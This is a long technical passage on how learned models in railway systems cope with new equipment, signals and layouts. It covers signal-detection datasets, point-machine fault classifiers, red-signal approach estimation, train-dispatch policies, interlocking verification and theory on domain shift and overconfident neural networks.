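Engineers could measure the effect of a camera change by mounting both cameras side by side, training a model on images from one and testing it on images from the other. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes data that would allow something close to this, with about seven million annotations. The data come from a track maintenance vehicle with six colour cameras, three infrared cameras and one radar, and from a Hamburg commuter train with three colour cameras, one infrared camera and four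 radars. The paper doesn't report training on one vehicle and testing on the other, so for cab cameras the effect of new hardware alone is still expected rather than measured.

### Where the training images come from

Harb and colleagues note that each country designs its own signals. Tagiew and colleagues add that the signals differ in shape, colour and placement. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which studies French signals, concludes that each operating domain needs its own dataset. Public datasets cover only small parts of this variety. Leibner, Hampel and Schindler (2023) took the images for *GERALD*, the main German signal dataset, from videos that railway enthusiasts filmed in drivers' cabs and posted on YouTube.

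| Dataset | Size | Source of the images | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRSign | 105,352 images in 393 video sequences | One train with two cameras, on one corridor near Paris | Six types of French signal panel |
| GERALD | 5,000 images | Cab-view videos on YouTube | Common German main-line signals |
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 moments, each recorded by nine cameras and other sensors | One vehicle in Hamburg, September 2021 | German signals only |
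| RAIL-BENCH, object and track images | 2,500 images | OSDaR23, its successor, unpublished recordings and YouTube | Position of light signals, without the aspect |

FRSign is the largest by far, but it averages 268 images per sequence, and each sequence shows one signal in one state. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* notes that its effective size is much smaller because neighbouring frames are so alike. The train ran twice a month between Villeneuve-Saint-Georges and Montereau. Harb and colleagues chose this corridor because most French panel types occur there. One type can show up to 18 aspects, so even a single line offers plenty of variety in signals, but little in surroundings. Harb and colleagues list rain, snow, fog and the rest of the country as future work.

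GERALD has fewer images but a wider variety of scenes. The enthusiasts presumably used many different cameras, which should help a model generalise to a new one, but nobody controlled the exposure.

RAIL-BENCH takes its 1,500 training images, 500 validation images and 500 test images from separate places, so a model can't score well by remembering a particular station. The test is therefore a fair measure of transfer to new places within the same mix of sources. It is a weaker measure of transfer to a new country or a new make of camera, because the split doesn't reserve either for testing.

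### Tests on unfamiliar recordings

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found. Scores here run from 0 to 100, and a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. The best detector in RAIL-BENCH scored 14.9 for signals after training on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Further training on RAIL-BENCH's own images raised this to 35.1. The score for people also rose, from 54.5 to 71.2, although everyday photographs contain plenty of people. The view from a train evidently differs enough from other photographs to affect the detection of even familiar objects.

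Models can lose much less accuracy when moved between railway datasets. Tagiew and colleagues describe RailSem19, an earlier dataset, as covering 38 countries. RAIL-BENCH compares three track detectors trained only on RailSem19 with the same three trained only on its own images. On RAIL-BENCH's test images, the detectors scored between 37.5 and 43.2 when trained on RailSem19 and between 37.0 and 45.6 when trained on RAIL-BENCH. Two of the three did slightly better with the RailSem19 training. RailSem19 has more than five times as many images as RAIL-BENCH's training set, which helps, and rails look much the same everywhere. Signal detection is unlikely to transfer as easily.

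A model can also score low on a second dataset because the two datasets were labelled differently. RailSem19's annotators mostly marked plants growing on the track as part of the track. A model trained on those labels scored 0.1 out of 100 for low vegetation between the rails when tested on RAIL-BENCH, whose annotators had marked such plants as vegetation. The same model design scored 39.9 after training on RAIL-BENCH. This gap is concept shift caused by the different labelling rules, and differences in the plants or cameras hardly explain it.

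The most direct railway test on new recordings is in *D7.5*, by a Deutsche Bahn team (Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues, 2025). The team took a detector trained on COCO, then trained one copy further on OSDaR23 and another on images from a railway test centre in Görlitz. In an evaluation added in 2026, they ran all three detectors on newer Deutsche Bahn recordings. They reported scores at a required overlap of 50 per cent between detected and labelled objects, and the average over stricter overlaps of up to 95 per cent.

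| Training | People, half overlap | People, stricter average | Trains, half overlap | Trains, stricter average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO only | 61.7 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| COCO, then Hamburg | 43.7 | 28.1 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| COCO, then Görlitz | 59.6 | 35.6 | – | – |

On test scenes from the Hamburg dataset itself, the extra training raised one strict measure by 181 per cent. On the newer recordings, the Hamburg copy was clearly worse at finding people than the detector it started from, and the stricter average over both classes fell from 17.3 to 15.4. The copy produced fewer false detections, but missed people were by far its most common error, and in obstacle detection a miss is more dangerous than a false detection. Neumaier and colleagues summarise their results as a substantial improvement, while acknowledging the weaker scores for people.

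The cause of the measured drop is uncertain. Neumaier and colleagues attribute the low train score to the new trains looking very different from those in Hamburg. Many of the new trains were also far away and filmed at night. In RAIL-BENCH, detectors trained on everyday photographs scored about 35 for trains, so darkness and distance probably contributed a lot to the zero in this test, though the detectors were of different designs.

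The new data also included recordings from the French railway SNCF, but Neumaier and colleagues left them out because SNCF had annotated them under a different scheme, so the test did not include a change of country. *D7.4* (2026), the Europe's Rail report on how the partners annotated these recordings, recommends more geographical and operational diversity.

*Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) tested models on current Austrian road signs, a proposed new Austrian set and German signs. Models trained on the German signs did poorly on the new Austrian ones, and vice versa, even though the new Austrian signs look closer to the German ones to a person than the current Austrian signs do. The Austrian redesign seemed to affect the models more than switching between the current Austrian signs and the German ones. If the same is true of railway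 signals, engineers can't judge by eye whether a new signal head is close enough to the old one for a model to recognise it.

### Point machines and their current curves

A point machine's current curve depends on its motor, gearbox and power supply as well as the condition of the points. A motor that delivers the same power at half the voltage draws about twice the current, and a different gearbox changes how long the movement takes. A model that has learned absolute values from one make may therefore classify a healthy machine of another make as faulty, or a faulty one as healthy.

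Even one type of machine can produce different curves in different places. Ci and colleagues, whose classifier the previous section described, found that MJ machines in a working metro produced curves with the same shape as those from the machine on their test bench, but with different heights. The curves looked alike after preprocessing.

The preprocessing is proprietary, so outsiders can't check what else it removes. Suppose it divided each curve by its own average. A healthy machine that peaks at 6 amperes and then runs steadily at 2 would have the same curve as one that peaks at 12 and runs at 4. But the division would also hide a supply fault that raised the whole curve by 30 per cent, though not friction that raised only the steady part. To choose the right preprocessing, engineers need to know which features vary with the make and which vary with faults, and these may differ for a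 new machine.

Ci and colleagues trained a classifier on MJ machines and used it on EbiSwitch machines, which also run on alternating current. This was the only case in which they used a trained classifier on a different type of machine. For the third type, P80, which runs on direct current, they trained a new classifier on 80 per cent of 1,133 labelled movements and tested it on the rest. They call their method technology-agnostic, and it worked on both kinds of supply with new training, but nobody knows how the MJ classifier would have done on a P80.

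The fault categories differed as well. The MJ training data included obstacles, friction and supply problems but no misaligned parts, which appeared only in the P80 data. The classifier would therefore have given a misaligned EbiSwitch machine one of the MJ labels, possibly "healthy". All 21 alarms on EbiSwitch were for obstacles. This could mean that none of the 17 machines was misaligned, or that some were and the classifier had no label for it.

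Some methods divide the curve into stages before classifying them, so a new machine can cause errors in the division as well as the classification. *Real-time and Downtime-tolerant Fault Diagnosis for Railway Turnout Machines* (2024) found that the accuracy of this division directly affects the later classifiers. In one example, a bad contact made the current jump mid-movement, and a purely numerical method misplaced a stage boundary. A neural network that scored the possible boundaries corrected the error. The jump came from a fault in a known machine, but a new make with an extra step in its healthy curve could plausibly cause similar errors in the same software.

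Results for other kinds of machinery are more encouraging. *AttenResNet18* (2025) adapted a classifier of rolling-bearing faults from one machine to another. In six transfers, each with the same four conditions to distinguish, its final accuracy was between 98.8 and 100 per cent. Accuracy was about 30 per cent at the start of training, close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. That starting figure doesn't show how well a model trained on the first machine would do on the second without adaptation, so the size of the original shift remains unknown.

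Average results can also hide lower accuracy under some operating conditions. In simulations of faults where wheels meet rails, *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance* (2025) found statistically significant differences in its model's performance between conditions. The model was nearly perfect in three conditions, but in another its accuracy dropped notably in two of the runs.

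None of these studies reports the accuracy of a point-machine model on a new type both before and after adaptation. One obstacle is the scarcity of labelled faults, which *Few-Shot Fault Diagnosis of Railway Switch Machines Using Regularized Supervised Contrastive Meta-Learning* (2026) describes as extremely limited in real operation. A test bench can supply more of them. Ci and colleagues collected their P80 data from a single machine in eight days, and 870 of the 1,133 movements had a fault. In comparison, the EbiSwitch machines in service produced 21 confirmed faults in 60 days.

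A railway could run a similar trial with each new type of equipment before installing it. Engineers would first test the existing model unchanged and count the faults it misses in each category, then retrain it and repeat the test on movements kept out of the training data. They would still need to check the result in service, because bench and metro curves differ.

### Track circuits after a renewal

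Track-circuit monitoring has a similar weakness. Some current leaks from one rail to the other through the sleepers and the ballast, the bed of stones beneath them. In a simplified example, leakage takes 30 per cent of the current on an old section, so 70 per cent reaches the relay. After the railway renews the ballast, leakage falls to 10 per cent and the healthy level rises to 90 per cent. If a developing fault then removes a fifth of the current that reaches the relay, the level falls to 72 per cent, which a model trained before the renewal would classify as healthy.

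The relay would still work as designed, so the railway would lose only the early warning. Replacing a direct-current circuit with an audio-frequency one causes a more obvious change, because the model may receive a type of signal it has never received before. Both effects are expectations based on how the circuits work, not measured results.

### Locating trains with optical fibre

Fibre-optic sensing is a possible alternative to track circuits. A device sends laser pulses into a fibre beside the line, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter some of the light back. Vibrations from a passing train alter this returning light. The light's delay shows where along the fibre the vibration occurred, because light takes about 10 microseconds to travel a kilometre and back. A learned model can estimate the train's position from the pattern of vibrations.

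A train's vibration passes through the ground and the cable's covering before it reaches the glass fibre. A cable buried in firm soil responds differently from one lying loose in a concrete trough, and frozen or waterlogged ground may change the response again. A model trained on one installation could therefore confuse a heavy train on a poorly coupled cable with a light one on a well-coupled cable. If the signal is weak enough, the model could miss the train.

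*Towards a Safe Machine Learning-Driven Continuous Trackside Train Localization System* (Üyümez, Pejic and colleagues, 2025) analyses the risks such a model poses for the railway, lists failures that could arise in training or in use, and proposes measures against each. Unlike the maintenance tools, this model would detect whether a track is occupied, which is a safety function. The paper does not measure how signals differ between sites, so here too the shift is expected rather than measured.

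One proposed measure is a separate monitor that uses rules based on physics to check whether the model's output is plausible. Because the rules are deterministic, engineers can validate the monitor under existing railway standards. One rule might be that a train can't vanish between two stations. That rule would help when a train stops, since a stationary train causes little vibration.

Such rules are less useful against a steady error. Suppose a contractor adds 20 metres of fibre while repairing a damaged cable. Every location beyond the repair is now 20 metres further along the fibre, and a model trained before the repair will place trains there 20 metres from where they are. The monitor might detect a jump as a train passes the repair. After that, the train's apparent speed and acceleration are correct, so rules about motion can't detect the error. A calibration run with a train whose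 position is known would correct it, provided that the contractor tells whoever maintains the model about the repair.

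## How new layouts change the inputs

A new junction may use only types of points, signals and track circuits that are in a learned model's training data, but arrange them in a way that no training site does. If engineers describe each site by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a platform, a level crossing or a steep gradient, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A training set of 2,000 sites covers at most 0.2 per cent of them. Railways will never build most of the other combinations, but the next layout they build may well have one that is missing from the training data.

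### When a new combination is harmless

A model can still be right about a new combination if the answer depends on only a few features at a time. For example, the time a train normally takes to cross a section of track might be a sum of effects from single features and pairs of features:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the site has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is a constant. Twenty features form 190 pairs, each with four possible settings. If every feature were present at half the sites, independently of the others, each setting would occur at about 500 of the 2,000 training sites. That is plenty of data for predicting all million combinations.

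This works only if the real railway has such a structure and the model has learned it. A model that has memorised whole layouts can do just as well on the training sites. The features also have to vary separately, and on a railway they often don't. Suppose that in the training data no 600-metre section has a platform and every 1,200-metre section has one. Trains take 40 seconds to cross the short sections and 140 to cross the long ones, including 60 stopped at the platform. A model could attribute the extra 100 seconds to the length, the platform or any mixture of the two. A train would take 100 seconds to cross a new 600-metre section with a platform, but models that fit the training data perfectly could predict anything from 40 to 140.

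Rare features cause a similar problem. If two features each occur independently at 2 per cent of sites, there is a 45 per cent chance that none of the 2,000 sites has both.

### Estimating approaches to red signals

In Britain, a classifier that estimates how often trains approach red signals has to work in places where training labels aren't available. A train passing a red signal without permission is called a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. One at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 led to a collision that killed 31 people. Safety staff want to know how often trains approach each signal at red, because each approach could result in a SPAD. Ten SPADs suggest a problem with the signal if trains approached it at red 1,000 times, but may not if they did so a million times.

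According to Rail Technical Strategy's *Data fusion tells us the number of signals approached at red*, the industry used to rely mainly on driver surveys for the number of signals approached at red. Since 2019 it has had a toolkit called Red Aspect Approaches to Signals (RAATS), which uses Network Rail's data feeds. The data come from train describers, the devices that show signallers which train is where. They divide the line into berths, sections of track that typically end at a signal. *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data*, by Zhao, Stow and Harrison, describes two kinds of message. C-class messages record each train's movement from one berth to the next. S-class messages record whether a signal is red or has cleared, but they cover only part of the network.

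The safety body RSSB and the University of Huddersfield therefore trained a classifier that needs only C-class messages. RSSB's *Using machine learning to reduce signals passed at danger* lists its inputs as berth length, the time the train occupied the berth, train type and network topology (how the tracks connect). The classifier is meant for areas without signal data, but its labels presumably came from areas that have it.

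RSSB's summary gives no accuracy figure, overall or for whole areas left out of training. RSSB's project page, *Using machine learning to estimate signal approaches from train movement data*, dates the work to 2019–2023 and makes further material available only to registered users. RSSB planned to include the method in the next version of RAATS. In *Strengthening our approach to train movement issues*, Harrison describes a newer tool that builds on RAATS and estimates how often trains encounter red signals, but does not say whether this tool includes the classifier.

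Zhao and colleagues' earlier method shows how much harder the task is without signal data, because it uses the time at which the signal cleared. It assumes that a train brakes at 3 per cent of gravity, or $a = 0.29$ metres per second squared, and stops 12 metres before the signal. If a train enters a berth of length $d$ at speed $V$ and the signal clears $t_a$ seconds later, the train has been standing for

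$$t_{\text{stop}} = t_a - \frac{V}{2a} - \frac{d - 12}{V}$$

seconds. A train that enters a 600-metre berth at 15 metres per second comes to a stand after about 65 seconds. If the signal clears after 90 seconds, the train has been standing for 25.

The newer classifier doesn't have the clearing time, so it has to infer a stop from the total time in the berth. Suppose one train stops for only a moment and pulls away as gently as it braked, while another of the same type crosses at a steady 8 metres per second because of a speed restriction. Both spend about 75 seconds in the berth, so the classifier receives identical inputs for them. Which answer is more likely to be right depends on how common red signals and speed restrictions are at that place.

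*Estimating the frequency of trains approaching red signals* found that about 3.3 per cent of approaches in seven signalling areas were to red signals, with large variation between areas and between individual signals. Suppose a classifier detects 90 per cent of red approaches and wrongly reports 2 per cent of the others as red. It would estimate 10.8 per cent at a signal where 10 per cent of approaches are red, but 2.9 per cent at a signal where 1 per cent are. Safety staff would then think that drivers at the second signal had nearly three times as many opportunities for a SPAD as they really had, and the signal's SPAD rate per red approach would look about a third of its true value.

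### Splitting the test by place

Zhao and colleagues also had to deal with missing inputs. Their formula could not classify 38 per cent of the approaches in which the signal was red when the train entered the berth, mostly because the berth length was unknown. To classify these approaches, they trained a classification tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, on approaches that the formula could classify. The tree counts an approach as a stop at red if the signal takes more than 92 seconds to clear. But a train that enters a 1,500-metre berth at 15 metres per second is still moving at about 7 metres per second after 100 seconds, so if the signal clears then, the tree wrongly counts the approach as a stop.

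The tree was trained on 80 per cent of the approaches and tested on the other 20 per cent, where it agreed with the formula in 84 per cent of cases. The formula is itself a model, so this figure does not measure how often the tree matched what the trains did. The paper does not mention keeping any area or signal out of the training data.

The database held 74 million approaches to 9,386 signals in 83 areas, or about 7,900 approaches per signal. If a random fifth of the approaches form the test set, nearly every signal in it also has thousands of approaches in the training set. This may not matter much for a tree that uses only two timings, because it can't tell one signal from another. A more flexible classifier that also receives the berth length could use a length of 1,137 metres to identify one particular berth and memorise what usually happens there.

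Suppose the average time that trains normally take to cross a berth has a standard deviation of 20 seconds between berths, and individual crossing times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds within each berth. With a random split, a model can learn each berth's average from thousands of crossings, so its typical error in the test is about 10 seconds. For a new berth, it can use only the average over all berths, so its typical error is $\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2}$, or about 22 seconds.

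Engineers can measure performance at new sites by keeping whole areas out of training, much as RAIL-BENCH does with its images. The sample is then much smaller than it looks, because the 74 million approaches come from only 83 areas. The spread between areas matters as much as the average. If accuracy averaged 90 per cent across the excluded areas, with a standard deviation of 4 points, about one new area in 20 would fall outside 82 to 98 per cent.

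Even this test is valid only if areas with signal data resemble those without. RSSB's *Research and innovation its not all about safety* states that RAATS covered one-third of the network, while *Rail Technical Strategy* states that signal data were available for about half of train movements. If both figures describe the same period, the covered part carries about twice as much traffic per unit of network as the rest. A classifier trained on the covered part would have learned mostly from busy lines, and the extension would apply it to quieter ones.

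### Checking areas without labels

No one can calculate the classifier's accuracy in its target areas from the existing data, because the data lack the signal states needed as labels. Staff would have to collect these another way. Zhao and colleagues checked their formula against notes from several days of riding in drivers' cabs around Merseyside, and against 35 records of trains stopping at red signals, taken from on-train data recorders. It was right about all 118 signals passed on the cab rides and all 35 recorded stops.

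This is encouraging, but the samples are small. If 5 per cent of the 118 approaches ended in a stop at red, the national average Zhao and colleagues found, only about six tested whether the formula could recognise a stop. The recorder data included only stops, so they could not be used to check for false reports of red. To measure a detection rate of about 90 per cent to within 3 points, staff would need around 380 red approaches. At a rate of 5 per cent, they would have to observe about 7,700 approaches, roughly 65 times as many as the cab rides covered. Using recorders would be much cheaper, but the sample would also need to include trains that did not stop.

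A railway can also test the classifier whenever a new area gains signal data. RSSB's *Improved mapping of signals to track sections* describes software that matches signals to berths. Its developers tried the software on five areas that previously had no mapping. If those areas also transmit S-class messages, engineers could run the classifier there before adding any of the new records to its training data.

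### Dispatching trains on unfamiliar networks

The red-approach classifier only estimates what trains did. A learned dispatcher chooses the order and routes of trains, so a change of layout affects its decisions directly. Knight (2022) modelled British traffic-management decisions and found that learned models matched the real decisions better than programmed rules did. The improvement was much larger at some conflict locations than at others, which suggests that each location has its own characteristics.

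Researchers can test dispatching on thousands of layouts in the Flatland simulator. *Improving Sample Efficiency and Multi-Agent Communication in RL-based Train Rescheduling* (2020) traces the simulator to Swiss Federal Railways. Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Flatland-RL* as a simplified two-dimensional grid. Trains move between cells in discrete steps. *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) explains that every test uses a randomised network. The usual failure is a deadlock, in which trains block each other so none can move.

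Many of the learned policies are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to the rewards that follow them. The main alternatives are conventional planners, which compute a schedule for each map and have no training data that a new map could differ from. *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021) reports that the best entries in the 2020 competition used planners.

The newest results are more favourable to learning. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to decide when each train enters the network and another to route it afterwards. They stopped training the routing policy once more than half of the trains arrived in tests with 15 trains and three cities. They then tested both policies together on 50 random cases at each of five sizes.

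| Trains in test | Cities | Compared with routing training (up to 15 trains, 3 cities) | Compared with dispatch training (10, 20 and 50 trains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | Within range | Fewer trains |
| 10 | 2 | Within range | Same number |
| 20 | 3 | More trains | Same number |
| 50 | 3 | More trains | Same number |
| 80 | 5 | More trains and cities | More trains |

With 7 or 10 trains, most methods did about equally well, and a planner that won the 2020 competition brought the most trains to their destinations. As traffic increased, the learned policies did better than the planner. With 80 trains, about half arrived, and on average no more than four were stuck in deadlocks. Many of the others did not set off in time to finish.

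The learned policies kept working at sizes well beyond those used to train the routing policy. When Castagna and colleagues replaced the learned dispatcher with a greedy one, the routing policy did as well as before with up to 10 trains, but deadlocks became common with more. The learned dispatcher may have helped by holding trains back, which kept the number on the network closer to what the routing policy had been trained on.

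The comparison with planners is less conclusive. Castagna and colleagues ran every train at the same speed, whereas the planner and an older learned method, TreeLSTM, had been designed for a mix of speeds. With uniform speed, about 64 of the 80 trains were active at once, compared with a peak of about 46 with mixed speeds. Both methods did worse than originally published. The planner was not fitted to example data, so its decline can't be a failure to generalise from training. Much of TreeLSTM's decline may also be due to the problem being harder. Castagna and colleagues have not yet tested their own policies with mixed speeds.

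The fall to about half of trains arriving doesn't measure the effect of the larger network alone, because even the best dispatcher might not be able to bring all 80 trains in on time. A policy trained from the start on 80 trains would be a better comparison, but the paper doesn't report one.

An unseen Flatland map is also closer to the training data than a new layout on a real railway. The same generator produces the training and test maps, with at most two tracks between cities in the tests, so a new map of a familiar size could have appeared in training. The larger tests also do not contain more disruption overall. The breakdown probability falls from 1 in 540 with 7 trains to 1 in 7,200 with 80. If this is the chance for each train at each step, the whole fleet has a breakdown about once every 77 to 90 steps at every size.

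### One program with verified data for each site

Interlockings also have to work on new layouts, and engineers have a long-established way of ensuring this. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes the main computer-based type of interlocking on British main lines. All installations run the same core program, and signalling engineers write data for each site that specify the rules for its points, signals and routes. These data are detailed enough to resemble a program.

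Iliasov and colleagues built a tool called SafeCap that checks each site's data against 55 signalling principles. One principle is that the interlocking must confirm that the track over a set of points is clear before it commands them to move. The tool proves that each principle holds when the system starts and that every possible update preserves it, so the principle always holds.

This method avoids counting combinations. A typical interlocking has up to about $2^{2000}$ reachable states, far more than anyone could test, but only about 10,000 possible updates. Checking roughly 50 principles against each update gives the tool about 500,000 statements to prove. The slowest of three recent projects, with 190 routes and 64 sets of points, took 265 seconds.

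By 2022 the tool had checked 26 British interlockings. In six trials it consistently found known errors, including some planted deliberately, in minutes rather than the weeks manual work would take. It also found places that were safe only because of rules elsewhere in the layout, so an engineer could make them unsafe by changing something that seemed unrelated. Familiar parts in new combinations therefore cause problems in conventional engineering too, but engineers can find these problems before a train runs. At that time the tool supplemented manual checks and tests.

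The proof also depends on the real site matching the plans. Installers must put the equipment where the plans show it and wire it to the right inputs and outputs. Neither SafeCap nor a learned model can correct for a signal installed in the wrong place.

A learned model could use the separation between a fixed core and verified site data. For the red-approach classifier, the site data would include berth lengths, track connections and the type of train each message refers to. Engineers could check the lengths and connections against the plans for each area, and reject an area with missing values instead of having the model infer them. These checks would catch wrong inputs but would not show that the model works properly on correct inputs from a new site.

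Engineers can still check the classifier against some rules without labels. Under the braking assumptions above, a train that enters a 600-metre berth at 15 metres per second and leaves after 45 seconds can't have stopped at the signal, so they can search for any such trains that the classifier reports as stopped. If they use a small classification tree rather than a large neural network, they can also read its rules, which is enough to find the 1,500-metre berth where the 92-second threshold fails.

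Each new site needs its own test for everything that such rules leave open, with labelled approaches for the classifier or simulated traffic for a dispatcher. Engineers usually know a new layout long before it opens, so they could run a dispatcher on it through thousands of simulated days, including breakdowns and closures, before approving the change. Testing the classifier would have to wait until trains had run and someone had recorded what the signals showed.

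## What a learned model does outside its training support

A learned model returns an answer for any input in the right format, even one from equipment that never appeared in its training data. Theory provides a limit on how often such answers are wrong, but the limit becomes useless when the new inputs are easy to tell apart from the training inputs. The model's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether it is guessing, because confidence can rise or fall on unfamiliar inputs depending on how they differ from familiar ones.

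### A limit on the error in operation

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit for classifiers with two possible answers, such as "healthy" and "faulty". Let $H$ be the set of rules that a training procedure can choose from. For every rule $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{operation}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{training}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

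The first term on the right is the rule's error rate on the training distribution, which we can estimate from ordinary test data. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of training error and operating error that any rule in $H$ achieves. If some recordings have opposite correct answers in training and operation, $\lambda$ may be large because no rule does well on both.

The middle term measures how different the two sets of inputs look to the rules in $H$:

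$$d_{H\Delta H} = 2 \sup_{h,\,h' \in H} \left| P_{\text{training}}\big(h(x) \ne h'(x)\big) - P_{\text{operation}}\big(h(x) \ne h'(x)\big) \right|$$

It depends on the pair of rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between training and operation.

The proof compares $h$ with the rule $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$. In operation, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in operation exceeds their rate in training by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}$. In training, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three limits gives the bound.

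Suppose healthy movements of an old point machine take about 3 seconds and faulty ones about 7. Each rule in $H$ reports a fault when a movement lasts longer than a set threshold. A new machine is always healthy and takes about 5 seconds. Thresholds of 4 and 6 seconds give the same answers for every movement of the old machine and opposite answers for every movement of the new one. The divergence is therefore 2, its maximum, and half of it is 1. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound rules out no possible error rate, even though the 6-second threshold classifies every movement of both machines correctly, which makes $\lambda$ zero.

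Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell old recordings from new ones. Strictly, this classifier must be one that flags where two rules in $H$ disagree. If the best such classifier misclassifies a fraction $a$ of the old recordings and $b$ of the new ones, half the divergence is $1 - a - b$. Error rates of 45 per cent in both groups give a value of 0.1, rates of 10 per cent give 0.8, and perfect separation gives 1. A neural network that can diagnose faults from the whole current curve can probably also identify the make of machine, so the bound is likely to be least informative for the most flexible models.

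Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term, which grows with the flexibility of $H$. For a simple set of rules with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, this term is about 0.57 at the 95 per cent confidence level with 10,000 unlabelled recordings from each distribution, and about 0.07 with a million from each.

Labels from the new equipment help more than additional unlabelled recordings. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that weights errors on labelled operating data by $\alpha$ and errors on the original data by $1 - \alpha$. This weighted error differs from the operating error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda)$. With full separation, a $\lambda$ near zero and $\alpha = 0.9$, the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. However, 90% of the weight is then on the railway's labelled operating recordings, which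 may be few.

### Confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, become more confident on sufficiently extreme inputs. Wrong answers would do less harm if a model's confidence fell whenever it had no relevant data.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each category's score changes at a constant rate, and the category with the largest slope eventually leads the others by a growing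 margin.

For example, suppose two categories have raw scores of $2x$ and $-x$. The confidence in the first is

$$p = \frac{e^{2x}}{e^{2x} + e^{-x}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3x}}$$

The model's confidence is 95.3 per cent at $x = 1$ and 99.99 per cent at $x = 3$. If all the training data lay between $-1$ and 1, its confidence would be highest where there was no data.

The result holds for almost every direction if no two categories have identical slopes. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes confidence rise more slowly. With a divisor of 3, confidence is 95.3 per cent at $x = 3$ and reaches 99.99 per cent at $x = 9$.

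A replacement sensor that reports milliamperes instead of amperes would multiply every input by 1,000. Hein and colleagues fed random noise to four image classifiers and scaled it up until the classifiers were 99.9 per cent confident. The typical scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28 across the classifiers. The factors for a point-machine model would differ, but 1,000 is far above that range. Checking that currents fall within a plausible range would catch this particular mistake.

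Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on ordinary images, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then trained a second copy of the network to spread its confidence evenly over the categories when shown noise, including noise altered to make it as confident as possible.

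| Images | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, with noise training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Smoothed random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The last three kinds of image belong to none of the ten categories, so an ideal classifier would give each category a probability of 10 per cent. Noise training achieved this for noise and greatly lowered confidence on house numbers, without increasing the error on CIFAR-10, but it had no effect on classrooms. A new signal head looks far more like existing signals than like noise, so noise training would probably be of little help on a railway.

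*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later solved the problem that the theorem describes by adding a category to the network. The paper proves that this category dominates the original ones far from the training data. The guarantee covers extreme inputs such as the milliampere readings, but not those only slightly outside the support, where inputs from most new equipment are likely to fall.

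### Reversion to a constant

The ordinary network was still too confident on the house numbers and classrooms, though less confident than on familiar images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) describe such falls in confidence in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight datasets of images and text, networks' outputs tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input, which for a standard classifier is the share of each label in the training data.

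Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the signals from unfamiliar inputs, which shrink from layer to layer. Each trained layer responds mainly to a few combinations of features that were useful in training, and unfamiliar inputs match these combinations less well. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are fixed numbers that the layers add to every input's signal. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced something close to the constant answer.

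A simplified fault detector shows how this fits with the result of Hein and colleagues. Let $s$ be how strongly a recording matches the fault patterns the detector has learned. The detector gives the recording a score of $2s$ for "faulty" and $3.48 - s$ for "healthy". The bias of 3.48 reproduces the proportion of healthy movements in the training data, which was 97 per cent.

| Strength $s$ | Hypothetical recording | Confidence in "faulty" |
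|---|---|---|
| 0 | Matches no fault pattern | 3% |
| 1 | Fault on a new machine that matches half as strongly | 38% |
| 2 | Fault on a familiar machine | 93% |
| 2,000 | The same fault, recorded in milliamperes | Almost 100% |

Reversion occurs when a change weakens the learned patterns, and extreme confidence when it magnifies them. The same network can do both.

The constant may be dangerous on a railway, although Kang and colleagues describe it as the most cautious prediction. If nearly all training recordings are healthy, a detector that reverts to the constant reports "healthy" with high confidence, which looks like a normal result. The effect depends on the mix of training labels. In the Alstom team's test-bench data from its P80 machine, 77 per cent of movements had a fault, so a detector that reverted to that mix would lean towards false alarms.

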